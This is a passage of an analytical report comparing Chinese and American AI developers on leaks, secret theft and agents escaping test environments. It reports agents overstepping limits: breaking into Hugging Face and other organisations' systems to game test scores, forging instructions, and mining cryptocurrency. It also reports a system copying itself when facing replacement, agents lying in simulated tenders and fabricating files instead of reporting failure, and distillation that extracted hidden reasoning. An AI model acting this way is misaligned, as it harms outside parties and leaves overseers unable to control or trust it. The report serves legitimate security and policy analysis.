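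DeepSeek and Alibaba both received an F for risk assessment. Scarce resources are a more convincing explanation for DeepSeek, which has a small staff, than for Alibaba, which is rich and has decades of experience running online services. Their shared grade therefore fits the political explanation better than the scarcity one, although xAI, which is also well funded and works in a democracy, received only a D-minus.

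## Data leaks, theft and protection of company secrets

A developer can choose not to publish a safety test, but it has less control over news of a leak, because security researchers, customers, rivals or prosecutors may reveal it first. Both views predict that Chinese developers leak more data and lose more secrets to thieves. The known cases are too few, and come to light too unevenly, to estimate a rate for either country. They are more useful for showing what caused the leaks and thefts, and how long companies took to fix the problems and tell people.

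### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used standard comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the methods and know-how behind a model.

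| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure to protect know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that watches key computers for intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No personal devices for research |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Strict policies on international travel |
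| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Travel restrictions and on-site living quarters |

Know-how is harder to guard than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few servers, while a valuable method may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Such methods are worth stealing because, between 2012 and 2023, better ones halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit careless staff and weak procedures.

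No developer's security level is known with certainty. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a project to make level 5 possible, estimated that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3. She added that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which falls short of RAND's benchmark for level 2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Google DeepMind said it had reached level 2, while OpenAI did not say which attackers it could stop.

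These estimates mainly concern American companies, and no comparable ones exist for Chinese developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found commitments to protect model weights in 11 companies' policies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no such policy by mid-2026, so outsiders have no published commitments to check their security against.

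### What open release leaves to protect

*Securing AI from exfiltration* calls most known Chinese frontier models "completely open weight and unprotected". This describes a choice about publication more than a failure of security, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. A developer that spends little on guarding weights it plans to give away may be acting sensibly, and ranking it below Anthropic on RAND's scale for weight security would be misleading.

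Weights still need protection until their release. The Indian Express reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for a two-week review. Theft during those weeks would have defeated the purpose of waiting. An intruder who secretly altered the weights before publication could do more damage, because everyone who downloaded the model would get the altered version. Thiergart expects sabotage to remain a danger even if China catches up and publishes its models, since rival states will have more reason to disrupt each other's work.

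Developers that release their model weights openly still need to protect source code, unpublished training methods and customers' conversations. Chinese and American developers have similar reasons to guard this information, so comparing how they protect it is fairer than comparing how they protect weights.

### An open database and an uninvited upload

In January 2025, days after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, the American security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Wiz said DeepSeek closed the database within an hour of being warned, but Wiz thought others had probably found it too.

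The same firm had found a similar mistake at Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft's AI researchers had shared a link to some training data that also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files, including employees' passwords and internal messages. The link had been live for almost three years. Microsoft is far older and richer than DeepSeek and operates in a democracy, so this kind of error can happen without a young company or one-party rule.

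In September 2026 Chinese programmers discovered that a feature of ZCode, Z.ai's coding assistant, was uploading their work to Alibaba Cloud without asking. One of them reports finding a 313-megabyte encrypted archive of a commercial project, which ZCode had tried and failed to upload 564 times (ferstar, 2026, *Inside ZCode*). Nearly 90 percent of the archive came from the project's Git folder, which stores earlier versions of the code and can contain passwords that programmers have since deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes* reports that ZCode did upload a much smaller file.

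Only Z.ai held the key to the archives, so users could not open them or confirm that they had been deleted. ferstar concludes that the company wanted to be able to read users' code whenever it liked. Z.ai blamed an indexing feature that was on by default. A server does have to read code to index it, but indexing the current code would not obviously require its whole history.

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar's account appeared, and said it had fixed the problem. By 21 September it had disabled some features and published ZCode's source code. It also said that NSFOCUS, a Chinese security firm, and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry had confirmed that the data had been deleted. Chengming Technology, a Chinese company, had complained that ZCode took passwords and employees' personal information, but it withdrew the complaint three days later, citing "wrong evidence".

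The case is a partial exception to the argument that failures stay hidden under one-party rule. Chinese programmers publicly criticised a prominent Chinese company and got a response within days, though the subject was not very political. The fault isn't unique to China either. Tom's Hardware cites reports that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, behaved similarly earlier in the year.

### Anthropic's allegation about forwarded requests

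Anthropic, a competitor, makes the most serious claim about Chinese developers' treatment of user data. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges as training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly picked out customers who used its models through certain coding tools. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi of replaying saved customer sessions through Claude, though not of serving Claude's answers to customers.

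If this is true, the developers exposed sensitive data to a foreign company. Anthropic says the requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, which someone probably affiliated with the Chinese army had uploaded. Other requests came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. Samm Sacks advises asking who operates the server, but that would not have helped these customers because they believed they already knew.

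Anthropic is well placed to know what reached its own systems, but it has no access to Moonshot's or DeepSeek's. It admits it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. Attribution is also difficult because developers share the proxy services that run the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi coming through accounts it had linked to Alibaba. It says it is highly confident in its attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

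Some news reports overstated the allegation. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* says DeepSeek rerouted more than 12.1 million exchanges, and *DeepSeek và Moonshot AI bị Trung Quốc điều tra*, from the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, says Moonshot passed on more than 23 million. Those are Anthropic's totals for all the distillation traffic it attributes to each company. Anthropic's only figure for customer requests that a developer forwarded is the 300,000 for Moonshot.

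Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's commerce ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. Its denial covers the copying of American models but not whether Chinese customers' data went abroad.

The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven developers in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. As of 22 September it had not decided on any penalty. The regulator can demand the developers' own records, so it could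 test the allegation better than any outsider, but it may never publish what it finds.

The allegation is hard to reconcile with the argument about compelled cooperation, which predicts that Chinese developers will expose users' data to the Chinese state. Here they allegedly exposed the state's own data to an American company to improve their models. If Anthropic is right, their motive was commercial and fear of the party did not stop them. Officials' choice of targets does suggest political priorities. The regulator is not focusing on Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of by far the largest distillation campaign. According to Kiến Thức, officials are checking whether data from the police, the army and state-linked companies reached American models.

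### Losses at American developers

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024. A free press exposed the failure, as we would expect from Sen's argument, but this took more than a year, and no American law required OpenAI to disclose it sooner.

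From May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge to make it look as though he was in the office. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage intended to benefit the Chinese government.

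Resisting insiders is part of RAND's level 3, so Ding's success suggests that even Google had not reached that level at the time. The case also shows why the number of thefts may not reflect how carefully companies guard their technology. China's government may increase losses at American companies by rewarding people who bring technology home. American developers are also more tempting targets because they are ahead, so they could suffer more thefts even with better protection.

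Suppliers are another weak point. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company, and took the names and email addresses of some customers of OpenAI's API. In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained entry to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that this happened on the day Anthropic released the model to a limited set of organisations. The group used the model but is not known to have taken its weights.

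Distillation bypasses the security around a model's weights, because the attacker needs only the model's answers. Anthropic normally hides Claude's full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. If its account is right, Anthropic failed for months to stop rivals from extracting some of what makes its models valuable.

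### Causes and delays compared

The table gives the known facts for each case. The second row rests on a rival's allegation.

| Case | Cause | Who found it | Time to repair | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, 2025 | No password | Wiz | Under an hour after warning | Wiz published after the repair; start of exposure unknown |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarding, 2026 *(alleged by Anthropic)* | Collecting training data | Anthropic | Unknown | Weeks to months after the activity, by Anthropic |
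| Z.ai's ZCode, 2026 | Uploads on by default | Chinese programmers | Fix announced the day ferstar published; features disabled within 3 more days | Same day as ferstar's post; start of uploads unknown |
| Microsoft link, 2023 | Link gave too much access | Wiz | 2 days after warning | About 3 months after warning |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Intrusion; method not public | Not public | Not public | Over a year, by the press |
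| Google and Ding, 2022–23 | Insider | Google | About 19 months after first copying | About 3 months after Google caught him, by prosecutors |
| OpenAI and Mixpanel, 2025 | Intrusion at supplier | Mixpanel | Not public | 17 days after Mixpanel noticed |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | Misused contractor access | Journalists | Not public | Within weeks, by the press |

Most of the causes are ordinary, such as a missing password, a careless default setting, a dishonest employee or a supplier with weak security. These can occur under any form of government, which supports the common-causes view of how leaks happen but doesn't show that leaks are equally common in both countries.

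American companies were not consistently quicker to disclose than Chinese ones. Z.ai admitted its fault within a day of ferstar's post, while OpenAI said nothing publicly about the 2023 intrusion until reporters found out. But the comparison favours Chinese companies, because outsiders found all three Chinese cases and could see the evidence on the internet, on their own computers or in their own traffic. Two of the American cases, the OpenAI forum and Ding's copying, happened inside the companies, where outsiders could not have seen them. No similar internal case is publicly known at a Chinese developer. The known cases don't show whether Chinese companies have had fewer intrusions and insider thefts or whether they and the authorities have kept them quiet.

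### Travel limits on Chinese staff

If Chinese developers do lose fewer secrets, one reason could be the state's control over their employees. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who did go abroad had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. Soon after, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

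RAND's framework partly supports the argument, because strict travel policies first appear at level 4 and outright restrictions at level 5. A researcher who stays in the country is harder for foreign intelligence services to approach and for foreign rivals to hire. China can also impose such limits quickly and informally. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry and thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce companies' productivity too much.

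But a travel ban is only one of dozens of measures at those levels, and it doesn't stop hackers. Weeks before the reports about travel, DeepSeek had left a database open without a password, which would fail even RAND's lower levels. Secrecy may also not be the main reason for the limits. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials also feared that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips, as they believe happened when Canada arrested a Huawei executive in 2018. And DeepSeek publishes much of what its researchers know, so confining them to China protects only what it hasn't published.

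There is little reason to assume that the Chinese state is unusually good at protecting data. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people, taken from a database that had been accessible without a password for more than a year. The US government discovered a comparable failure of its own in 2015. Hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen the background-check records of more than 21 million people.

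## AI agents that left their test environments

A developer has to guard against its own AI agents as well as against thieves. In the public record for 2026, agents built by American developers broke into other organisations' systems several times, but nobody has produced evidence that an agent from a Chinese developer did the same. This record is evidence against both views, which imply that Chinese developers contain their agents less well than American ones. American agents may actually have escaped more often, or Chinese escapes may have stayed secret.

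### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but they were supposed to stay off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet anyway and ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging platform, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 28 July, in an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services.

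The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have counted. They wrongly believed that the scoring was stricter than it was, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain. The motive was not political, and it could arise at any developer that rewards agents for test scores.

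OpenAI had some warning. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and exchange messages with other agents. In early July agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Security staff made repairs and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Theorists of autocracy expect bad news not to reach the top of a hierarchy because subordinates fear their rulers. Bad news also failed to get through at OpenAI, a private company in a democracy, where fear is not the obvious reason.

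Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a source. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked it to the break-in the next day and admitted its part on 21 July. It later let three outside investigators spend a total of six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

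### Other American cases

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had reached the internet from an outside supplier's test environment, or while working with one, and entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

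In early August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a security test. In September the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the portal holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agent was working on a research task. News emerged the same month that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages there. China's Ministry of State Security publicised that case, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

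Another agent misused a website without breaking into anything. On 18 July, an Anthropic model that was testing randomly chosen websites sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable". The police announced the incident while Anthropic was still planning its own report.

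American models also overstepped limits in tests run by the British government. UK AISI tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond what the tests allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it found no evidence of real-world harm, according to *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), an analysis by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

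Totals depend heavily on what counts as one case. The AI Incident Database lists all of UK AISI's findings as one incident, whereas the institute counted 19 actions. Felony Bench, a satirical website, had counted 17 cases by late August, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests*. Eight involved Anthropic's models, eight OpenAI's, one Meta's and none Google's.

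### Cases involving Chinese models and companies

The best-known Chinese case resulted mostly from an American company's mistake. On 6 August Frontier Security, a Silicon Valley start-up, announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its sandbox during a security test and found the answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Frontier Security argued that this was potentially more harmful than OpenAI's incident because anyone can download K3. Wired and Reuters covered the story the same day. Two days later Frontier Security acknowledged that it had left GitHub on the list of sites the model could visit. *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?*, an issue of AI Under Heaven, the newsletter for which Colville writes, points out that K3 only read the answers, attacked nothing and apparently went nowhere else.

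K3 looked for a way to cheat once it had the chance, which is some evidence of how Moonshot trained it. But Moonshot did not run the test, so the case is not evidence of how Moonshot contains its own agents.

In the second case, the company was Chinese and the models are unknown. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents running on Tencent's cloud tried 2,818 times to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, such as which entrance people use at a zoo or museum. When Amap blocked them, they tried other ways in. Most attempts failed, but a few returned data, including visitor arrivals at Chengdu Zoo. Swarmchasers, a volunteer research group that tracked the activity and published a report on it, found no sign that the agents had reached private systems. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the agents stayed inside their sandbox.

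On 16 October, two days after the report, Tencent acknowledged that the agents were its own. It said it had been using them to evaluate other companies' models, not its Hunyuan models, and that some had browsed in ways it did not intend. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* calls this apparently the first known incident of rogue agents that a major Chinese company has acknowledged. Tencent did not say whose models they were. Some agents told the researchers that they were Claude, but the researchers doubted this after analysing the agents' writing. According to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*, a source familiar with Tencent's work had told the researchers that the models came from third parties.

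A security specialist quoted by Inc. Russia argued that what matters is who controls the agents, not whether the model is Chinese or American. Cases should be sorted this way when comparing how developers practise security, so the K3 case counts against an American start-up and the Amap case against Tencent, regardless of who trained the models.

### Sandbox problems in Chinese technical papers

Colville examined the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 and found that all the developers were struggling with *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI blames the same behaviour for the attack on Hugging Face. In one paper, Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking an unavoidable result of training a model for long enough towards an imperfect goal.

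The developers' accounts differ in how much they admit:

- DeepSeek reports the most. Its agents reached GitHub although the company had denied them access, tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems.
- Z.ai and Xiaomi report that agents used network access available from their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test.
- Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". It does not mention agents leaving the sandbox.
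- MiniMax describes reward hacking in mathematics and in chatbots but is silent about sandboxes.

Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers. Qwen3.8 also made such attempts. The study did not measure how often the attempts succeeded, and Alibaba competes with Z.ai.

None of the papers reports an agent that broke through a properly closed sandbox or harmed another organisation. DeepSeek's account comes closest. It describes forbidden internet access and a failed internal service, which resembles what OpenAI saw in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. DeepSeek responded by tightening its access controls. It is unclear whether its agents would otherwise have gone further, since they may have been less capable than OpenAI's or had less time.

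Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had connected to an outside computer without being told to and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it, and there was no evidence that it had established itself on the outside computer.

The table lists the main cases by who ran the agents. "Intrusion" means that they entered a system belonging to somebody else without permission.

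| Case | Who ran the agents | What they affected | Intrusion? | Who first made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *American operator* | | | | |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Servers, some private data, accounts on other services | Yes | Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its part 5 days later |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | Australian government portal | Yes | Australian government |
| Three organisations | Anthropic | Their live systems | Yes | Anthropic |
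| False murder tip | Anthropic | Police tip website | No | Philadelphia police |
| Meta's security test | Not public | Another company's systems | Yes | Confirmed by Meta |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Nothing; read answers on GitHub | No | Frontier Security |
| *British operator* | | | | |
| Tests of seven models | UK AISI | Live internet; no known harm | Not reported | UK AISI |
| *Chinese operator* | | | | |
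| Amap | Tencent | Map service; no private systems | None found | Swarmchasers |
| Training of DeepSeek's models | DeepSeek | Its own internal systems | None reported | DeepSeek |
| ROME | Alibaba-linked researchers | Computing power; contact with an outside machine | None found | The researchers |

### The Reuters review

Reuters journalists reviewed over 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry. They found no evidence that Chinese-powered agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Most of the misbehaviour they found occurred in controlled experiments, many of which researchers had designed to provoke it.

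In one March 2026 experiment, agents competed for customers' contracts in a simulated tender. Researchers told each agent what its product could do and what the customer required. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84 percent. The agents became more deceptive after learning from earlier rounds. Results for American models were similar.

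In another study, 11 agents received tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents running on both Chinese and American models guessed at answers or fabricated files instead of reporting failure, even though they had information showing that the task could not be done as requested. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a system running on an Alibaba model had copied itself to another computing environment, without being instructed to, after finding information that it was about to be replaced.

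Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told Reuters that "the ingredients necessary for an uncontrolled escape are present". The experiments support the common-causes view of the models' behaviour, since developers in both countries have produced agents that cheat and conceal failure. They are much weaker evidence about containment, because the researchers, not the developers, supplied the test environment. The finding of no escapes depends on what people had published or were willing to tell a reporter, so Chinese developers may have had escapes that were not reported.

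### More capable agents and more tests

American agents may have escaped more often because they are better at escaping. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 completed much less of a simulated network attack than the most capable American models. An agent that stops halfway through an attack does no harm outside its test environment. Eric Xu's remark that Chinese developers need further advances is consistent with this explanation.

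UK AISI's tests give some support to this reading. The same observers recorded every model's actions, so a developer's willingness to disclose could not affect the count, and one of the seven models still accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. But GPT-5.6 Sol, another very capable model, took only two. A model must be capable enough to escape, but its training also seems to influence whether it tries.

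American developers also run more of the tests in which agents escape. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that they do substantially more voluntary testing than Chinese developers. Anthropic's figures show three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that had made only 10,000 runs would expect 0.2 incidents and have roughly a four in five chance of seeing none. A developer can therefore have no recorded incidents because it has done little testing. The calculation is rough, since the runs differed in how dangerous they were and several may have shared one faulty set-up.

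The tests were also unusually risky. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford University, told Xinhua that the breakout happened only because developers had deliberately turned off the safeguards. If so, part of the American list resulted from testing that a careful developer should do, but in a secure sandbox.

### More disclosure

The other reading is that American developers and their victims reveal more. Anthropic's case is the best evidence for this. The company searched for intrusions only after OpenAI's admission, and two of the three affected organisations didn't know about them. If Anthropic hadn't searched, or had kept quiet, at least two of its three intrusions would probably have remained unknown. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but no Chinese developer has announced one.

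METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that METR found in public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, three come from an OpenAI blog post, and none involve Chinese agents. Anthropic probably accounts for most of them because it describes more of its agents' misbehaviour in enough detail for METR to use. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's, or that Chinese agents never misbehave.

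Some critics think American companies publicise their incidents as advertising. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". That motive may encourage companies to publish, which would lengthen the American list even if there were no difference in safety. Advertising explains OpenAI's later report less well, because OpenAI restricted access to the research model, delayed training runs and described warnings that its staff had failed to follow up.

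Chinese state bodies also have an interest in publicising American failures, as the Ministry of State Security and Xinhua have both done. Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, warned in September of "extreme loss-of-control risks" after incidents at major technology companies, but did not say whether she meant American or Chinese ones. American reporters gave in to a similar temptation when covering Kimi K3, so the public in each country can easily hear more about the other country's rogue agents than about its own.

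### Whether a Chinese incident would stay hidden

Colville argues that a Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face attack might never become public. Under Chinese law, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities, and both developers and victims answer to those authorities. Many developers also have no whistleblower policy. Colville adds that public information about emergencies of all kinds has declined under Xi Jinping. He expects what appears in technical papers to depend on decision-makers at each developer and the leadership above them.

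One reply is that American developers did not volunteer everything either. Hugging Face, the Australian government and Philadelphia police each spoke before the developer had published its own account. If victims reveal many of these incidents, the candour of American companies matters less than Colville's question about Chinese developers suggests. A Chinese agent that got onto the open internet could easily end up in the systems of a foreign company, which could complain without Beijing's permission. In Kimi K3's case and in several of the Chinese papers, the agents went to GitHub, which is American.

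This reply has two weaknesses. Victims often fail to notice, as did two of the three victims in Anthropic's case, and those that do notice may need the developer to identify the source. Hugging Face could not name OpenAI when it announced the attack. The public learned the source because OpenAI matched the attack to its own records and disclosed it. If the agents had belonged to a developer that kept silent, the attack might have remained unsolved.

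The Amap case is a small test of Colville's argument, with mixed results. Alibaba, the victim, declined to comment, as Colville might have predicted. But outside researchers traced the activity to Tencent's cloud, and Tencent admitted it within days. The admission did Tencent little harm, because the agents' queries were about zoo entrances and the company could say that the models were somebody else's. It might behave very differently if its own model had stolen data from a bank. DeepSeek's paper is better evidence of voluntary disclosure, because nobody outside the company could have known that its agents had forged instructions and crashed its systems.

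### What a short list can show

A simple calculation shows how far a difference in reporting could distort the comparison. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that ten incidents happen in each country, and that each one becomes public with probability 0.6 in the United States and 0.1 in China:

- expected American reports: 10 × 0.6 = 6
- expected Chinese reports: 10 × 0.1 = 1
- chance of no Chinese reports at all: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

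In this example, the two countries have the same number of incidents, but China appears to have one-sixth as many as the other country, and there is about a 35 percent chance that it appears to have had none. The expected counts would be the same if China had only two incidents and a reporting rate of 50 percent. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so nobody can tell these situations apart from a count of six against one.

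The lack of reported incidents in China is still some evidence that there were none. At a reporting rate of 0.1, the chance of hearing about no incidents is 35 percent if China had ten and 100 percent if it had none. The lack of reports should therefore roughly triple the odds that China had no incidents rather than ten. The chance of hearing about none falls below 5 percent only if China had at least 29.

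The calculation assumes that each incident becomes public or stays hidden independently of the others. That may be wrong for China, where one instruction from officials could cover every developer. Suppose instead there is a 90 percent chance that officials suppress all ten incidents and a 10 percent chance that they suppress none. The expected number of reports is still one, but the chance of seeing no reports rises from 35 to 90 percent, so a lack of reports would be almost useless as evidence of whether incidents had occurred.

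Reporting rates probably also vary with how serious an incident is. A serious intrusion in the United States is more likely to become public than a minor one, because the victim has more reason to notice and complain. Chinese officials, however, may have more reason to suppress a serious incident. The minor incidents that DeepSeek and Tencent have acknowledged are therefore a poor guide to whether worse ones have occurred.

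## Study designs that could separate the explanations

Counts of escaped agents, test scores and audits of published documents all compare developers that differ in much more than their government. The political-system view, however, is about how the same developer would practise security under another political system. A hypothetical DeepSeek might have the same staff, money, chips and customers as today, but answer to an elected government and independent courts, with reporters free to investigate it. The effect in dispute is the difference between that company's security practice and the real DeepSeek's.

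Nobody can observe the imaginary DeepSeek. The statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers have to use other developers as stand-ins, so the gap they measure has two parts:

observed gap = effect of party rule on Chinese developers + gap that would remain if those developers worked in a democracy

Suppose that jailbreaks succeed 60 percent of the time on Chinese models and 20 percent of the time on American ones. If the success rate on the Chinese developers' models would have been 50 percent in a democracy, party rule accounts for 10 points of the 40-point gap, but if it would have been 25 percent, party rule accounts for 35. The observed rates are the same in both cases, so a useful study needs a way to estimate the rate in a democracy, which nobody can observe.

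Consider a hypothetical DeepSeek operating under a different political system. It would still have a shortage of chips, because the US government caused that shortage. The Chinese Communist Party may be partly responsible for how open Chinese models are, so a careful study would estimate the political system's effect on security twice, once comparing only equally open models and once without adjusting for openness.

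### Seven confounders

At least seven other things differ between Chinese and American developers and could affect security:

| Confounder | Difference between the countries | Possible effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chinese models trail by several months | Weaker models may resist attack less well but escape less often |
| Release date | Chinese models of equal capability come out later | Later developers can learn from attacks on earlier models |
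| Openness | Most leading Chinese models are open-weight; most American ones are closed | Fewer filters, and perhaps less effort on a product the developer gives away |
| Budget | Chinese developers have less money and fewer staff | Fewer people to test models and guard systems |
| Firm age | Four of the seven leading Chinese developers date from 2019 or later | Less experience |
| Customers | American developers probably have more large corporate customers | More pressure to show that products are secure |
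| Chip access | Export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy | Less computing power for testing |

Matching Chinese and American models on capability can mean comparing models of different ages. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall capability as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. An American model released at the same time as GLM-5.2 is more capable. A tester can't match on both capability and release date, but can make each comparison separately and see whether the results agree.

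Some of these differences can be as large as the gaps that analysts attribute to politics. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tried published jailbreaks on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They succeeded 70.8 percent of the time on the smallest model, 51.2 percent on the middle one and 12.6 percent on the largest, a gap of 58 percentage points between models from the same Chinese company. Size may not explain the whole gap, since Pal ran the two smaller models locally in compressed form and reached the largest through a hosting service.

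American policy could make the confounders harder to separate. Writing for CNAS in August 2026, Remler wants a response to Chinese models that builds the evidence base, but also wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". If Washington succeeds, those developers will have fewer resources, and it will be harder to tell whether any new security gap comes from party rule or from the lack of resources.

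### What eight models from two countries can show

Suppose a tester runs the same attacks on four Chinese and four American models, and every Chinese model does worse than every American one. A permutation test calculates how often so clean a split would occur if nationality had nothing to do with the scores:

1. Rank the eight models from worst to best.
2. Imagine handing out four "Chinese" labels at random. There are 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 ways to do this.
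3. Count the ways that split the models as cleanly as the real result. One gives the Chinese models the four worst places and another gives them the four best.
4. Divide. The two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

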